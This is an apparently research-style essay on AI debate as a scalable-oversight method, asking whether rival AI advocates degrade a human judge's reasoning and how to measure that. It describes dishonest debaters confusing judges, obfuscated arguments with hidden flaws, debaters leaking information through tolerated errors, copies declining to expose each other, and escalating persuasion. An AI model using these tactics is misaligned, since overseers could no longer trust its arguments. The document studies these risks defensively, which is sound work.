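Warnings about AI persuasion seem to reduce its effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in which an AI tried to change people's minds about politics. Before the conversation, some people read a short notice that AI models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Without the notice, opinions moved about 8 points out of 100 in the AI's direction. The notice reduced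 this change by 48%. The reduction did not differ significantly across topics, or between an AI that used facts and one that appealed to emotion. The notice hardly changed people's general trust in AI.

If a warning halved both the average push from each advocate and its variation between patients, the patient in the noisy-push example would be right 79.3% of the time instead of 71.8%. The actual improvement may be smaller, because Orchinik and Rand measured only average changes in opinion.

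Debate judges may already have some of this benefit. A notice that told people which way the AI would argue worked no better than the general one, which suggests that people mainly need reminding that the AI is trying to persuade them. A debate judge knows that from the start, so an opponent's warning may add less. The warnings in these experiments also came from researchers, whereas in a debate they would come from a rival with a stake in the verdict.

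It is also unclear whether the notice improved anyone's judgment. The AI argued against whatever people already believed, on political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so a smaller change of mind was not necessarily a better one. Orchinik and Rand say that future work should look for ways to make people more discerning and not just more sceptical. An opposing expert made Levett and Kovera's jurors more sceptical but not more discerning, since they doubted all the expert testimony, good and bad. If every warning halves the effect of the next argument, the patient ends up closer to the opinion he had that morning, even when the arguments against it are good.

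Training might work better than a notice. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) object that detectors and disclaimers treat people as passive recipients of what AI produces. They developed an exercise in which people play a language model in training, which is meant to make them harder for AI to persuade. Judges could do a similar exercise before a debate, when neither advocate can slant the lesson. Judges can also notice and resist manipulation on their own, as some did in experiments on AI debate.

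### Arguing back

People normally protect themselves from persuasion by arguing back, but they seem to do this less with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with an AI that was trying to change their minds. Some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people said that an AI's position was fixed or that it couldn't really hold an opinion, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind.

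An AI opponent could fill this gap. The patient may not bother to tell the surgery advocate that its figures look old, but the physiotherapy advocate will. An opponent may also be better placed to press the point. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group employees questioned an AI's suggestions for a business case. The more they challenged the AI, the harder it defended its answer. Someone who argues back alone may only get a longer and more forceful version of the same case.

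On the other hand, the patient might leave all the arguing to the advocates. If he thinks both positions are fixed, he has even less reason to join in, and he could spend two hours agreeing with whoever spoke last. Tomaino's experiments had only one AI, so they don't show which is more likely.

People also don't reliably learn from experience which AI to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed questions about science, logic and probability with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. When they found out the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently wrong AI 21% of the time, compared with 67% for a consistently right one. When they did not find out, the wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%.

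The knee patient won't know for months whether he chose well. An opponent's objections can't replace that feedback, because in a debate with assigned sides the physiotherapy advocate will object whether or not the surgery advocate is wrong.

### Testing susceptibility with two advocates

No experiment described here shows that one AI advocate makes a judge more responsive to another. The fear-then-relief studies come closest, but they involved strangers asking for favours. A direct test would give two groups of patients the same reassurance from the physiotherapy advocate. Beforehand, one group would hear the surgery advocate's alarming version of the risks, and the other would hear a calm version with the same facts. If views were recorded just before and after the reassurance, and the first group's shifted more, the alarm would have raised their susceptibility.

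Even then, the frightened group might have had more to be reassured about. The researchers could test whether the swing had also impaired their thinking by asking both groups, straight afterwards, to spot the flaw in an unrelated trial. Repeating the question an hour later would show whether the effect lasts long enough to matter to a judge who takes time over the verdict. A third group could hear the alarm, followed by a rival who names the tactic before reassuring them. This would test whether a warning still works when it comes from someone who wants to win.

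The Polish results may not carry over to text. *There is More to Social Influence Techniques Than Meets the Ear* (Geertzema, 2007) found that the effect of fear followed by relief depended on the requester's nonverbal behaviour, which an AI that only writes doesn't have.

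## Whether rival advocates have a reason to damage the judge

Only one advocate can win a debate, so anything that helps one must hurt the other. If the surgery advocate gains by confusing the knee patient, the physiotherapy advocate loses and should try to clear up the confusion. So it seems odd to worry that the two would damage his judgment together.

But one of the advocates is usually wrong, and confusing the judge helps that advocate. In the earlier example where patients lost track in 30% of cases and guessed, their accuracy fell from 84.1% to 73.9%. The advocate for the worse treatment therefore won 26.1% of the time instead of 15.9%. Among the 30 confused patients in every 100, guessing raised that advocate's wins from about 5 to 15.

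If a coin flip decides who argues for which treatment, each advocate is wrong half the time. With the confusion, it gains ten points when it is wrong and loses ten when it is right, so it still wins half its debates overall. An advocate that knows it is wrong in a given debate has a good reason to confuse patients, but this incentive doesn't show up in overall win rates.

Advocates may not know which of them is right. If an advocate thinks its side has a probability p of being right, and the judge's accuracy is a, it expects to win with probability pa + (1 − p)(1 − a). If confusion lowers the judge's accuracy by D, the advocate's chance of winning changes by D(1 − 2p), so it gains from the confusion whenever it thinks its side is more likely wrong than right. If D is ten percentage points, an advocate that gives its side a 40% chance of being right gains two percentage points.

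Two copies of the same AI that have seen the same evidence should agree about which of them is probably right. The one that is probably wrong then has a reason to confuse the patient, and the other has an equally strong reason to stop it. If they have seen different evidence, each may know the worst weakness in its own case and think it is probably losing. Both would then try to confuse the patient, although at most one of them would gain.

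An advocate that completely confuses the judge wins only half the time, because the judge then chooses at random. An advocate with a convincing lie can win more often than that. Deliberate confusion therefore mainly helps an advocate that expects to lose a clear debate and has no convincing lie to tell.

The weaker side might not be the only source of damage. Both advocates could harm the judge's reasoning as a by-product of trying to win, or they could work together towards something else they both want.

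### Escalation

In the noisy-push example, each advocate's persuasion moves patients by an unpredictable amount. Suppose each advocate can choose whether to push in this way or to leave the patient with the evidence. The results, averaged over patients who need surgery and patients who need physiotherapy, are as follows:

| Who pushes | Surgery advocate wins | Patient chooses the better treatment |
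|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 84.1% |
| Only the surgery advocate | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Only the physiotherapy advocate | 28.9% | 71.1% |
| Both | 50% | 71.8% |

Each advocate wins about 21 more debates in every 100 by pushing, whatever its rival does. So both push, though neither wants to harm the patient. Each still wins half the debates, and the patient is 12 points less accurate than if both had held back.

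Even an advocate that knows it is right should push, whether or not its rival does. If surgery is better, its advocate wins 84.1% of the time when neither side pushes and 92.1% when only it pushes. If its rival pushes, it wins 50% of the time by holding back and 71.8% by pushing too. It would win more often if neither side pushed than if both did, but it can't stop its rival from pushing.

On average, neither advocate would lose anything under a rule against pushing the judge. But the advocate with the wrong answer would still want to break it, and a rule against "persuasion" would be hard to write and even harder to enforce. AI debaters trained to win have bluffed and escalated in experiments, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) lists making judges harder to hack as future work.

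### Goals that both advocates share

If the advocates care only about winning, they can't gain by cooperating, because any deal that helps one hurts the other. To have a reason to cooperate, they need to share another goal. Suppose the company that runs both advocates charges by the minute and has trained them to keep patients talking. Each can then drag out the debate without giving the other an advantage, and neither has a reason to object when the other does it.

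A debater can sometimes pursue a second goal without hurting its chances of winning. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, model a debater that tries to maximise its chance of winning plus λ times some hidden goal, where λ is the weight it gives that goal. The debater has to report a long series of probabilities, and its opponent can challenge any report that is too inaccurate. The rules tolerate small errors, which the debater can use to leak information about something unrelated to the question. It leaks very little in each report, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If the errors are small enough, they don't affect who wins.

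Holland and colleagues suggest checking for errors that persist over several rounds, which makes more work for whoever runs the check. The hidden goal they consider is leaking information, which needn't harm the judge. But they point out that a debater with several winning arguments can choose which to use, how to frame them and in what order. A debater that wanted to tire the judge could presumably pick the most tiring combination. And if both debaters were copies of an AI with that goal, neither would want to expose the other.

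This kind of cooperation is less of a worry if the advocates disagree about anything important. In the model in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), two competing persuaders are enough to give the listener the full benefit of their information, unless their aims are perfectly aligned. The aims of two advocates seeking opposite verdicts should be far from aligned. But the model is about what the persuaders tell the listener, and the patient in the two-hour debate might hear every relevant fact and be too tired to use any of them.

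### Deliberate confusion between human debaters

People who have to defend a wrong answer try to confuse the judge. In late 2019, a team at OpenAI held debates on tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues say in *Writeup* that the early debates didn't work reliably, even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

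The dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or asked new questions to take control of the conversation. They also exploited ambiguity. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside, one debater argued that the iceberg's "displacement" increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. The debater defended the first half of this argument by taking "the iceberg" to mean only the ice, and the second half by taking it to mean the ice and the air. The honest debater could explain the switch, but not easily in the few words available, and judges found it hard to follow.

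The researchers' remedy was cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know how the argument has developed since, so it has to say what "the iceberg" means without knowing which meaning will help its side later. Human debaters can't copy themselves, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

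These debates show that confusing the judge is a natural tactic for the weaker side. But the researchers were looking for the most devious strategies they could find, so the debates don't show how often an AI would choose this one. They also can't show what happens when both debaters try to mislead, because only one in each pair was trying to.

### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a harder problem that appeared once these were partly solved. A dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal flaw that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. As far as they could tell, a debater could make such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

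One example uses a very large number called RSA-2048. The honest debater uses a quick test to show that the number has prime factors, without finding them. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below X and none above it. At least one of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding out where a factor lies, and neither debater can do that.

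A similar trick works in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of those two claims is false. The debater then splits each claim in the same way, and after ten rounds of splitting the argument has 1,024 parts, only one of which is false. A judge who checks 23 parts at random, the number the knee patient had time for, has about a 2% chance of finding the false one.

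The honest debater can say only that the conclusion is wrong and that each part of the argument has a small chance of being the false one. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. The parts the judge checks will always be true in the correct argument and almost always true in the flawed one. Barnes and Christiano found that to side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about some small step, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

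Suppose the surgery advocate forecasts the next ten years of the patient's life from 40 assumptions about matters such as re-injury, arthritis and time off work. The physiotherapy advocate knows that the forecast contradicts what happened to thousands of similar patients. It can't tell which assumption is wrong, so it says that something in the forecast must be, which sounds weak after 40 specific claims.

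The opponent may even make matters worse. The patient might have been suspicious of such an elaborate forecast from a lone advocate. But when a capable rival has examined it and failed to name an error, he could reasonably take this as a sign that there isn't one. Under Barnes and colleagues' early rules, judges were supposed to make a similar inference from objections that nobody had raised. In this way, two advocates can do more damage than one, even if the judge is well rested and one of the advocates is completely honest.

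### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that an honest debater can win without finding the flaw. A debate under their rules goes as follows:

1. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
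3. The prover picks a smaller claim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the claim the prover picked, until a person judges the last one directly.

The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and the estimator loses as many points as the prover earns. If the prover hides one false claim among ten and doesn't know which it is, the estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't reliably predict which of those probabilities is too high, so it earns almost nothing.

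Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can keep a lying prover's reward low on average without vastly more computing power than the prover. They also prove that an honest prover can secure a minimum reward against any estimator, as long as it can answer every smaller claim and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts create only a small doubt about its conclusion. Formally, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is a fairly small number.

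Suppose the surgery advocate relies on the majority result of 30 trials, 20 of which favour surgery. At least five of those 20 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If each trial has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of failing. For the forecast with 40 assumptions, all of which must be true, ρ is 40, so the same 1% chance of error in each assumption gives the conclusion up to a 40% chance of failing.

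Under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rules, a fragile argument loses even when it is correct. If the best case for surgery depends on 40 steps, the surgery advocate can't win with it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, since the rules provide no way to distinguish a correct fragile argument from a false one.

How much this helps in practice is unclear. In the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the work, Barnes writes that the new rules don't solve her original examples. But she thinks obfuscated arguments might be rare, and that her honest debaters could perhaps have made their arguments more stable by relying on more independent lines of evidence. Irving adds that the two debaters must know roughly the same things. A much stronger prover could still hide flaws from a weaker estimator.

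*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives newer rules with stronger guarantees for the same kind of problem. The second debater can either show that the first one's argument is too fragile, which wins the debate, or pick one of its parts to examine. If the 20 trials for surgery don't amount to a true majority, at least five of them must be wrong, so a random pick has at least a one in four chance of catching the lie. Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers every question instead of an average over many.

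Li and colleagues also point out that all earlier theory of debate treats human judgment as a black box that answers questions. Their own proofs do the same, so they leave out any effect of the debate on the judge, as Irving and colleagues' original theorem does. The rules might still protect the judge, because he has to judge only one small claim at the end and could skip the two hours of argument that led to it.

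Even a judge who never changes can make systematic mistakes. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) warns that trained debaters might steer debates towards questions that people get wrong. If people misjudge 1% of ordinary questions, debaters that ended every debate in that 1% would face a judge who was always wrong. Irving suggests letting the debater who disputes a claim overrule the judge on a small share of questions, so that the claim stands only if it survives that many errors. A commenter asked how to measure that share for questions with no known answer. Irving replied that more expert time could help in some cases, and that otherwise he would raise the share until the debates stopped being useful and then lower it a little.

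That would protect against mistakes the judge was going to make anyway. But if the debaters make his reasoning worse, an error rate measured before the debate would be too low.

### Why economists expect competition to inform the judge

Many of economists' results on rival persuaders favour debate, partly because competition can motivate people to look for evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole showed in 1999 that, when information is hard to gather, hiring two advocates with opposed interests works better than hiring one unbiased investigator. An investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides may seem to have found nothing, which makes it hard to reward the effort, whereas each advocate can be rewarded for winning their side of the case.

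Competition can also make persuaders reveal what they know. In *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011), several persuaders each choose what evidence to produce, and a listener sees all of it before deciding. A persuader can add to what the others reveal but can't take anything away. If the surgery advocate would do better by telling the patient about a trial, it will, and the physiotherapy advocate can't undo that. Information therefore stays hidden only if neither advocate would gain by revealing it, which is less likely when their interests conflict.

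For that reason, more competition tends to produce more information. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* considers the case closest to a debate, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses, and finds that there is always an equilibrium in which everyone reveals everything. Competition can still backfire in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, because the persuaders may settle on different evidence that is less useful to the listener. In the version published in 2017, Gentzkow and Kamenica call the effect of competition ambiguous in general, and identify the condition on the available evidence under which competing persuaders never reveal less than colluding ones.

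These models assume that the listener understands the evidence and updates her beliefs correctly. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines what happens if she doesn't. It assumes she can verify whatever the parties tell her. If she is also sophisticated and knows what each party wants, she may not need competition at all, since she can infer that anything a party withholds is unfavorable to it. If she is unsophisticated or badly informed, competition isn't generally enough, although it can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

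That last point counts in favour of debate, where the advocates' interests are completely opposed. But an unsophisticated listener is different from a damaged one. The knee patient may never think to ask why one advocate hasn't mentioned a trial, yet he can still learn from it when the other advocate brings it up. If two hours of argument have left him unable to follow a trial, hearing about it won't help him.

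A listener may be able to protect herself by deciding in advance how to respond to the persuaders. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) shows that she can choose a response rule, possibly a randomized one, that makes honesty an equilibrium for them. But she then has to follow the rule. The patient might decide to ignore any claim that isn't backed by a trial, then forget to do so when someone describes his knee giving way in front of a car.

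Some experimental evidence also supports competition. *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021) found that adding a second persuader led to more information and better results for the listener, though the persuaders still didn't reveal everything. They chose how noisy a signal to send, but couldn't make the listener's task harder by talking for two hours or upsetting her.

### Judges whose abilities the advocates can change

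*Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* comes closer to describing a judge who gets tired, because attention takes effort in its model. Its example is a doctor choosing between two companies' drugs. Changing her belief that a drug is good from μ to x takes k(x − μ)² of effort, so becoming surer takes more effort. She can skim the research or ignore it, and she can choose one drug without reading anything about the other.

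When studying a drug takes enough effort, the doctor does best to study only one company's drug. If that company hides something, she can study the other company's drug instead and choose just as well, so the first company gains nothing by hiding information. When studying takes little effort, the companies no longer reveal everything. The doctor may therefore do worse when studying takes modest effort than the model's main result suggests.

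The doctor is hard to damage because she can stop reading the journal whenever she likes. The main result also holds in a variant of the model where her costs depend on what the companies publish, but even there she decides how much to read. A judge who has promised to hear both advocates can't respond to a tedious one by listening only to the other, and if the first speech wears him out, he may get no benefit from the second.

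Allowing for this would undermine the main reason to expect competition to inform the judge. Suppose the patient has understood three good trials, and the surgery advocate then makes 37 new claims. If the patient can now remember only one of the trials, the advocate has taken information away from him, which is impossible in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model. The physiotherapy advocate can remind him of the other two, but that also takes time and attention.

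In Persson's model of information overload, experts can use up a decision-maker's attention. But the model doesn't include two rivals arguing about the same question, one of whom would gain by keeping the judge's mind clear.

The outcome of that contest depends heavily on how long it takes to undo confusion. Suppose the advocate who is wrong can make a misleading point in one minute, and the advocate who is right needs three minutes to clear it up. If each has an hour, the first can make 60 misleading points and the second can clear up only 20, leaving 40. If clearing up a point takes 30 seconds instead, none remain, and the second advocate has half an hour left to make its own case. The human physics debates suggest that clearing up confusion can be slow, and for obfuscated arguments it may be impossible. None of the work described here compares the two times for capable AI advocates.

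## Measuring damage to judgment apart from changes in the verdict

Two advocates can each win half their debates while the judge gets worse at telling which of them is right. Suppose three judges decide the same 200 knee cases. Surgery is the better treatment in 100 of them and physiotherapy in the other 100. Advocate A always argues for surgery, and advocate B always argues for physiotherapy.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
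|---|---|---|---|
| Picks surgery when surgery is better | 84 of 100 | 62 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Picks surgery when physiotherapy is better | 16 of 100 | 38 of 100 | 37 of 100 |
| Share of debates A wins | 50% | 50% | 66% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 62% | 79% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.99 | 0.61 | 1.98 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | 0 | −0.66 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.61 |

Judge 1 picks the worse treatment for 32 patients and Judge 2 picks it for 76, but counting wins would show no difference between them. Only Judge 3 would look suspicious from the win rate, and Judge 3 makes 42 mistakes, fewer than Judge 2.

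Win rates are no more informative when the debaters are AIs in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* points out that the rate can stay level while both debaters change their strategies. The researchers had to match each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent to see whether either was still improving.

### Discrimination and lean

Accuracy catches the trouble with Judge 2, but it also makes Judge 3 look somewhat damaged. Signal detection theory separates the two cases with a pair of formulas:

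d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of cases in which the judge picks surgery when surgery is better, and F is the share in which the judge picks surgery when physiotherapy is better. The function z is the inverse of the Φ used in the earlier examples. It converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. For Judge 1, z(0.84) is 0.994 and z(0.16) is −0.994, so d′ is 1.99 and c is 0.

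*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses these formulas to study when AI models choose to act. It explains d′ as the distance between two sets of evidence, measured in units of their spread. In the earlier examples, the patient's evidence averaged +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so d′ was 2. The criterion, c, is the point where the judge switches from one answer to the other. Judge 3's criterion is −0.66, so this judge picks surgery even when the evidence slightly favours physiotherapy.

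The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If Judge 3 required a little more evidence before choosing surgery, its accuracy would return to about 84%. Judge 2 already uses the best threshold, so changing it would lower accuracy further.

In the worked example with noiseless pushes, a lone advocate lowers the patient's accuracy from 84.1% to 73.9% but leaves d′ at 2, so all of the damage comes from lean. With noisy pushes, one advocate lowers d′ from 2 to 1.41, and adding the second lowers it to 1.15. The second drop doesn't show up in accuracy because the second advocate also removes the lean.

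AI judges are a real example of Judge 3. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models check another AI's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations met all of the user's requirements, and others failed one. The models' accuracy fell from 80% to 70% as the recommender gave longer accounts of how carefully it had checked its recommendations.

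With long accounts, the models became more suspicious and wrongly rejected 60% of the good recommendations instead of 39%. They caught at least 99% of the bad ones throughout, and d′, which measures how well they told good from bad, showed no sustained fall (2.42 with no account and 2.68 with the longest).

A change in lean can leave discrimination almost unchanged, but it doesn't always, so discrimination is worth checking too. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a test in which AI models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. Telling the models that 80% of the texts came from AI, instead of 20%, moved the criterion, which measures lean, by an average of 1.19. In the comparisons where the models gave a reasonable mix of answers, d′, which measures discrimination, changed by only 0.10 on average. But in a third of all the comparisons, the models gave the same answer to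 nearly every text whatever the prompt, and such answers provide almost no information about discrimination.

Small samples cause a related problem. If a judge picks surgery in all 10 cases where it is better, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. The usual fix, given in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), is to add half a case to the count and one to the total. This turns 10 out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11, or 95.5%.

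Researchers also need a rule for how large a change in d′ must be to count. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of an AI model that assesses damaged buildings, treats a result as a pure shift in criterion if c changes by more than 0.10 and d′ by no more than 0.10. That threshold is too strict for a small experiment. With 200 cases, the standard error of Judge 1's d′ is about 0.21, so two identical judges would often differ by more than 0.10 by chance. A confidence interval around the change would be more useful.

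### The Matthews correlation

The formula for d′ assumes that both sets of evidence follow bell curves with the same spread. The Matthews correlation needs no such assumption, because it comes straight from four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of cases in which the judge picks surgery rightly and wrongly, and TN and FN are the same counts for physiotherapy. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge who guesses scores about 0. Judge 1's score is (84 × 84 − 16 × 16) ÷ 10,000, or 0.68.

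*The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) recommends the MCC because a judge can score highly on it only by doing well on all four counts. But the MCC also depends on more than how well a judge tells the cases apart. Judge 3 gets 0.61 and Judge 1 gets 0.68, even though they do this equally well.

Accuracy becomes much less trustworthy when one side is right more often. If surgery were better in 150 of the 200 cases, a judge could be right 75% of the time by always picking surgery, without reading anything. Judge 3 would be right 87% of the time and would appear to beat Judge 1, who would still be right 84% of the time, even though both would have a Matthews correlation of 0.63.

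For this reason, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, scored AI judges with macro-F1, which averages a judge's separate scores on correct and incorrect answers, instead of relying on accuracy. They also counted wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately. A new experiment can avoid much of the problem by making each side right half the time, but it should still report both kinds of error.

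### Confidence

A judge can stay equally accurate but become worse at estimating how often it is right. Suppose Judge 2, who is right 62% of the time, says "62% sure" after every case. A patient who hears this knows to get another opinion. If the debate leads Judge 2 to say "90% sure" every time, the verdicts are still right 62% of the time, but the patient may go ahead with an operation without getting another opinion.

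The Brier score measures this by averaging (1 − p)², where p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer, so lower is better. Judge 2 scores 0.236 when saying 62% and 0.314 when saying 90%. Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would score 0.25, which is better than Judge 2's score when saying 90%.

The Brier score combines discrimination with calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches the share of verdicts that turn out right. To look at calibration alone, researchers can sort verdicts into bins by confidence:

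ECE = Σ (nᵦ ÷ N) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here nᵦ is the number of verdicts in a bin and N is the total. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0 for the modest version of Judge 2 and 0.28 for the overconfident one.

Good calibration doesn't rule out damage, because a judge who has learned nothing and always says "50%" has an ECE of 0 if right half the time. It doesn't rule out bias either. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested models that return a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text, and found that the better-calibrated ones were not less biased.

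Another useful measure is how much a judge's confidence differs between right and wrong verdicts. For one of Chen and colleagues' models, reported confidence averaged 94.9 out of 100 when the model correctly accepted a recommendation and 94.4 when it wrongly rejected one. That difference is too small to help anyone decide which verdicts to check. Another model's confidence dropped by 15.7 points when it made the same mistake, which would help with that decision.

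### Verdicts that depend on order or wording

If the knee patient would have picked physiotherapy after hearing the speeches in the other order, something other than the evidence decided his verdict. As with the alarmed patients earlier, this won't show up in the win rate if the order is set by a coin flip.

People and AI models sometimes change their minds for no particular reason, so a changed verdict alone doesn't show that order mattered. Lukassen and colleagues therefore ask the same question twice. CR is the share of verdicts that stay the same on this repetition, and RR is the share that stay the same after an irrelevant change, such as swapping the two answers. The excess is E = CR − RR. If 90% of verdicts stay the same on repetition and 75% stay the same after a swap, the swap accounts for an excess of 15 percentage points.

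Without this correction, an erratic judge would look biased. On one set of questions, one of the models that Lukassen and colleagues tested changed about one in ten of its verdicts when they simply asked again.

The method works less well on people, because someone who gave a verdict ten minutes ago will probably remember it and stick to it. The alternative is to present the two sides to different groups in different orders and compare the groups' verdicts. This shows whether order affects verdicts on average, but not which people's verdicts it would have changed.

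### Planted flaws and stated reasons

A judge may give the right verdict without understanding why it is right. Planting a known flaw is a good way to test for this. A researcher might give half the judges a fair summary of a physiotherapy trial and the other half a summary that counts patients who later had surgery as physiotherapy successes. Each judge then says whether the summary supports its conclusion.

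Both versions are necessary because a patient who has decided that all trials are rubbish will report every real flaw, but also many that aren't there. A fall in d′ for flaws means the patient has become less able to spot them, while a shift in the criterion alone means he has become more suspicious or more trusting.

The flaw must be hard enough that some people miss it. Chen and colleagues always showed the review that exposed the error, and the models caught nearly every error, so detection had little room to improve. They note that a long account might still hide a less obvious error. A debate study could reasonably use flaws that about 70% of people catch without hearing any advocates.

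Judges can also explain their verdicts. When Chen and colleagues' models rejected a bad recommendation, they named the requirement that the restaurant actually broke 98% of the time, so they were not catching errors just by rejecting everything. Two AI models sorted all 934 reasons for wrongly rejecting good recommendations into categories, and two people independently sorted 103 of them without knowing which version the judging model had seen. Agreement was 0.87 between the two people and 0.71 to 0.76 between the people and the AI models, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

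After a debate, raters would have to be careful not to reward good memory, because a judge who has just heard two eloquent speeches can repeat an argument without being able to use it. They would learn more by asking a question that neither advocate answered, such as what result from a new trial would change the judge's mind. Every judge should have to answer, since those most confused by the debate may be the least likely to volunteer an explanation.

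### Unrelated questions and recovery

None of these measures shows whether the damage outlasts the debate. The knee patient might have been unable to follow the last half hour but still able to choose a mortgage afterwards, or he might have been too tired to do either.

To find out, researchers could expand the test suggested earlier for fear and relief. Straight after the verdict, every judge would answer 20 questions about unrelated studies, half of them with a planted flaw. A random half of the judges would then rest for 20 minutes while the others did light clerical work, and everyone would answer 20 more. The explanations discussed earlier lead to different predictions:

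| Cause of the damage | Unrelated questions straight afterwards | After 20 minutes of work | After 20 minutes of rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Fatigue | Worse | Still worse | Better |
| Relief or surprise | Worse | Normal | Normal |
| Distrust of all studies | Worse | Still worse | Still worse |

These predictions are rough, and a debate could have several of these effects at once. But the comparison with clerical work matters because without it, a shock that wears off by itself would look like fatigue cured by rest.

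The two sets of 20 questions must be equally difficult, or half the judges should get them in the opposite order. *Re-examining the bad news game* (2025) shows why. It reports a test in India of a game meant to help people recognise misinformation, which swapped the headlines people judged before and after playing. Overall, there was no significant change in discrimination or response bias. But the people who got the headlines in the same order as in an earlier study seemed to have become more sceptical after playing.

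Scepticism alone can also look like better judgment. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023) explains that if most of the false posts in a test look true at first, and most of the true ones already look doubtful, people who start doubting everything will appear to have improved. The 20 questions therefore need separate scores for discrimination and lean, as the debate does.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes a somewhat similar test. After reading a debate about one claim, some people answered a question about another claim on the same general topic. This tests whether what they learned carries over to related questions. Testing for damage would require questions on a topic the debate didn't cover, so that nobody could have learned the answers from it.

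### The decisive experiment

An experiment to test for damage and compounding needs judges who do better than chance without advocates. If they can only guess, they are right half the time and have no discrimination for manipulation to reduce. So everyone should first read the same page of evidence about a case, and the cases should be ones that about 75% of people get right from that page alone.

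Researchers would then randomly assign each person to one of eight groups:

- no advocate;
- a neutral text;
- advocate A only, honest or manipulative (two groups);
- advocate B only, honest or manipulative (two groups);
- both advocates, honest or manipulative (two groups).

The neutral text should be as long as the advocates' speeches and cover the same evidence without arguing for either side. Suppose accuracy is 75% with no advocate, 72% with the neutral text, 74% with two honest advocates and 62% with two manipulative ones. Reading the extra text would then lower accuracy by 3 points, honest argument would recover 2 of them, and manipulation would lower accuracy by 12 points compared with honest debate. Without the neutral text, a researcher couldn't tell whether honest debate had no effect or two opposite effects of similar size.

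When there are two advocates, each should get half the words a single advocate would get, so that every judge reads the same amount. This makes the experiment fairer but less realistic, since a second advocate usually adds to the reading. Another group could read both advocates at full length, with a neutral text of the same total length as a control.

The honest and manipulative versions of an argument should use the same facts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) show how to do this with detective stories. They created an ordinary AI debate about each story, then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon. They did this both for the side accusing the culprit and for the side accusing an innocent suspect, to separate the effect of the tactic from the effect of being right.

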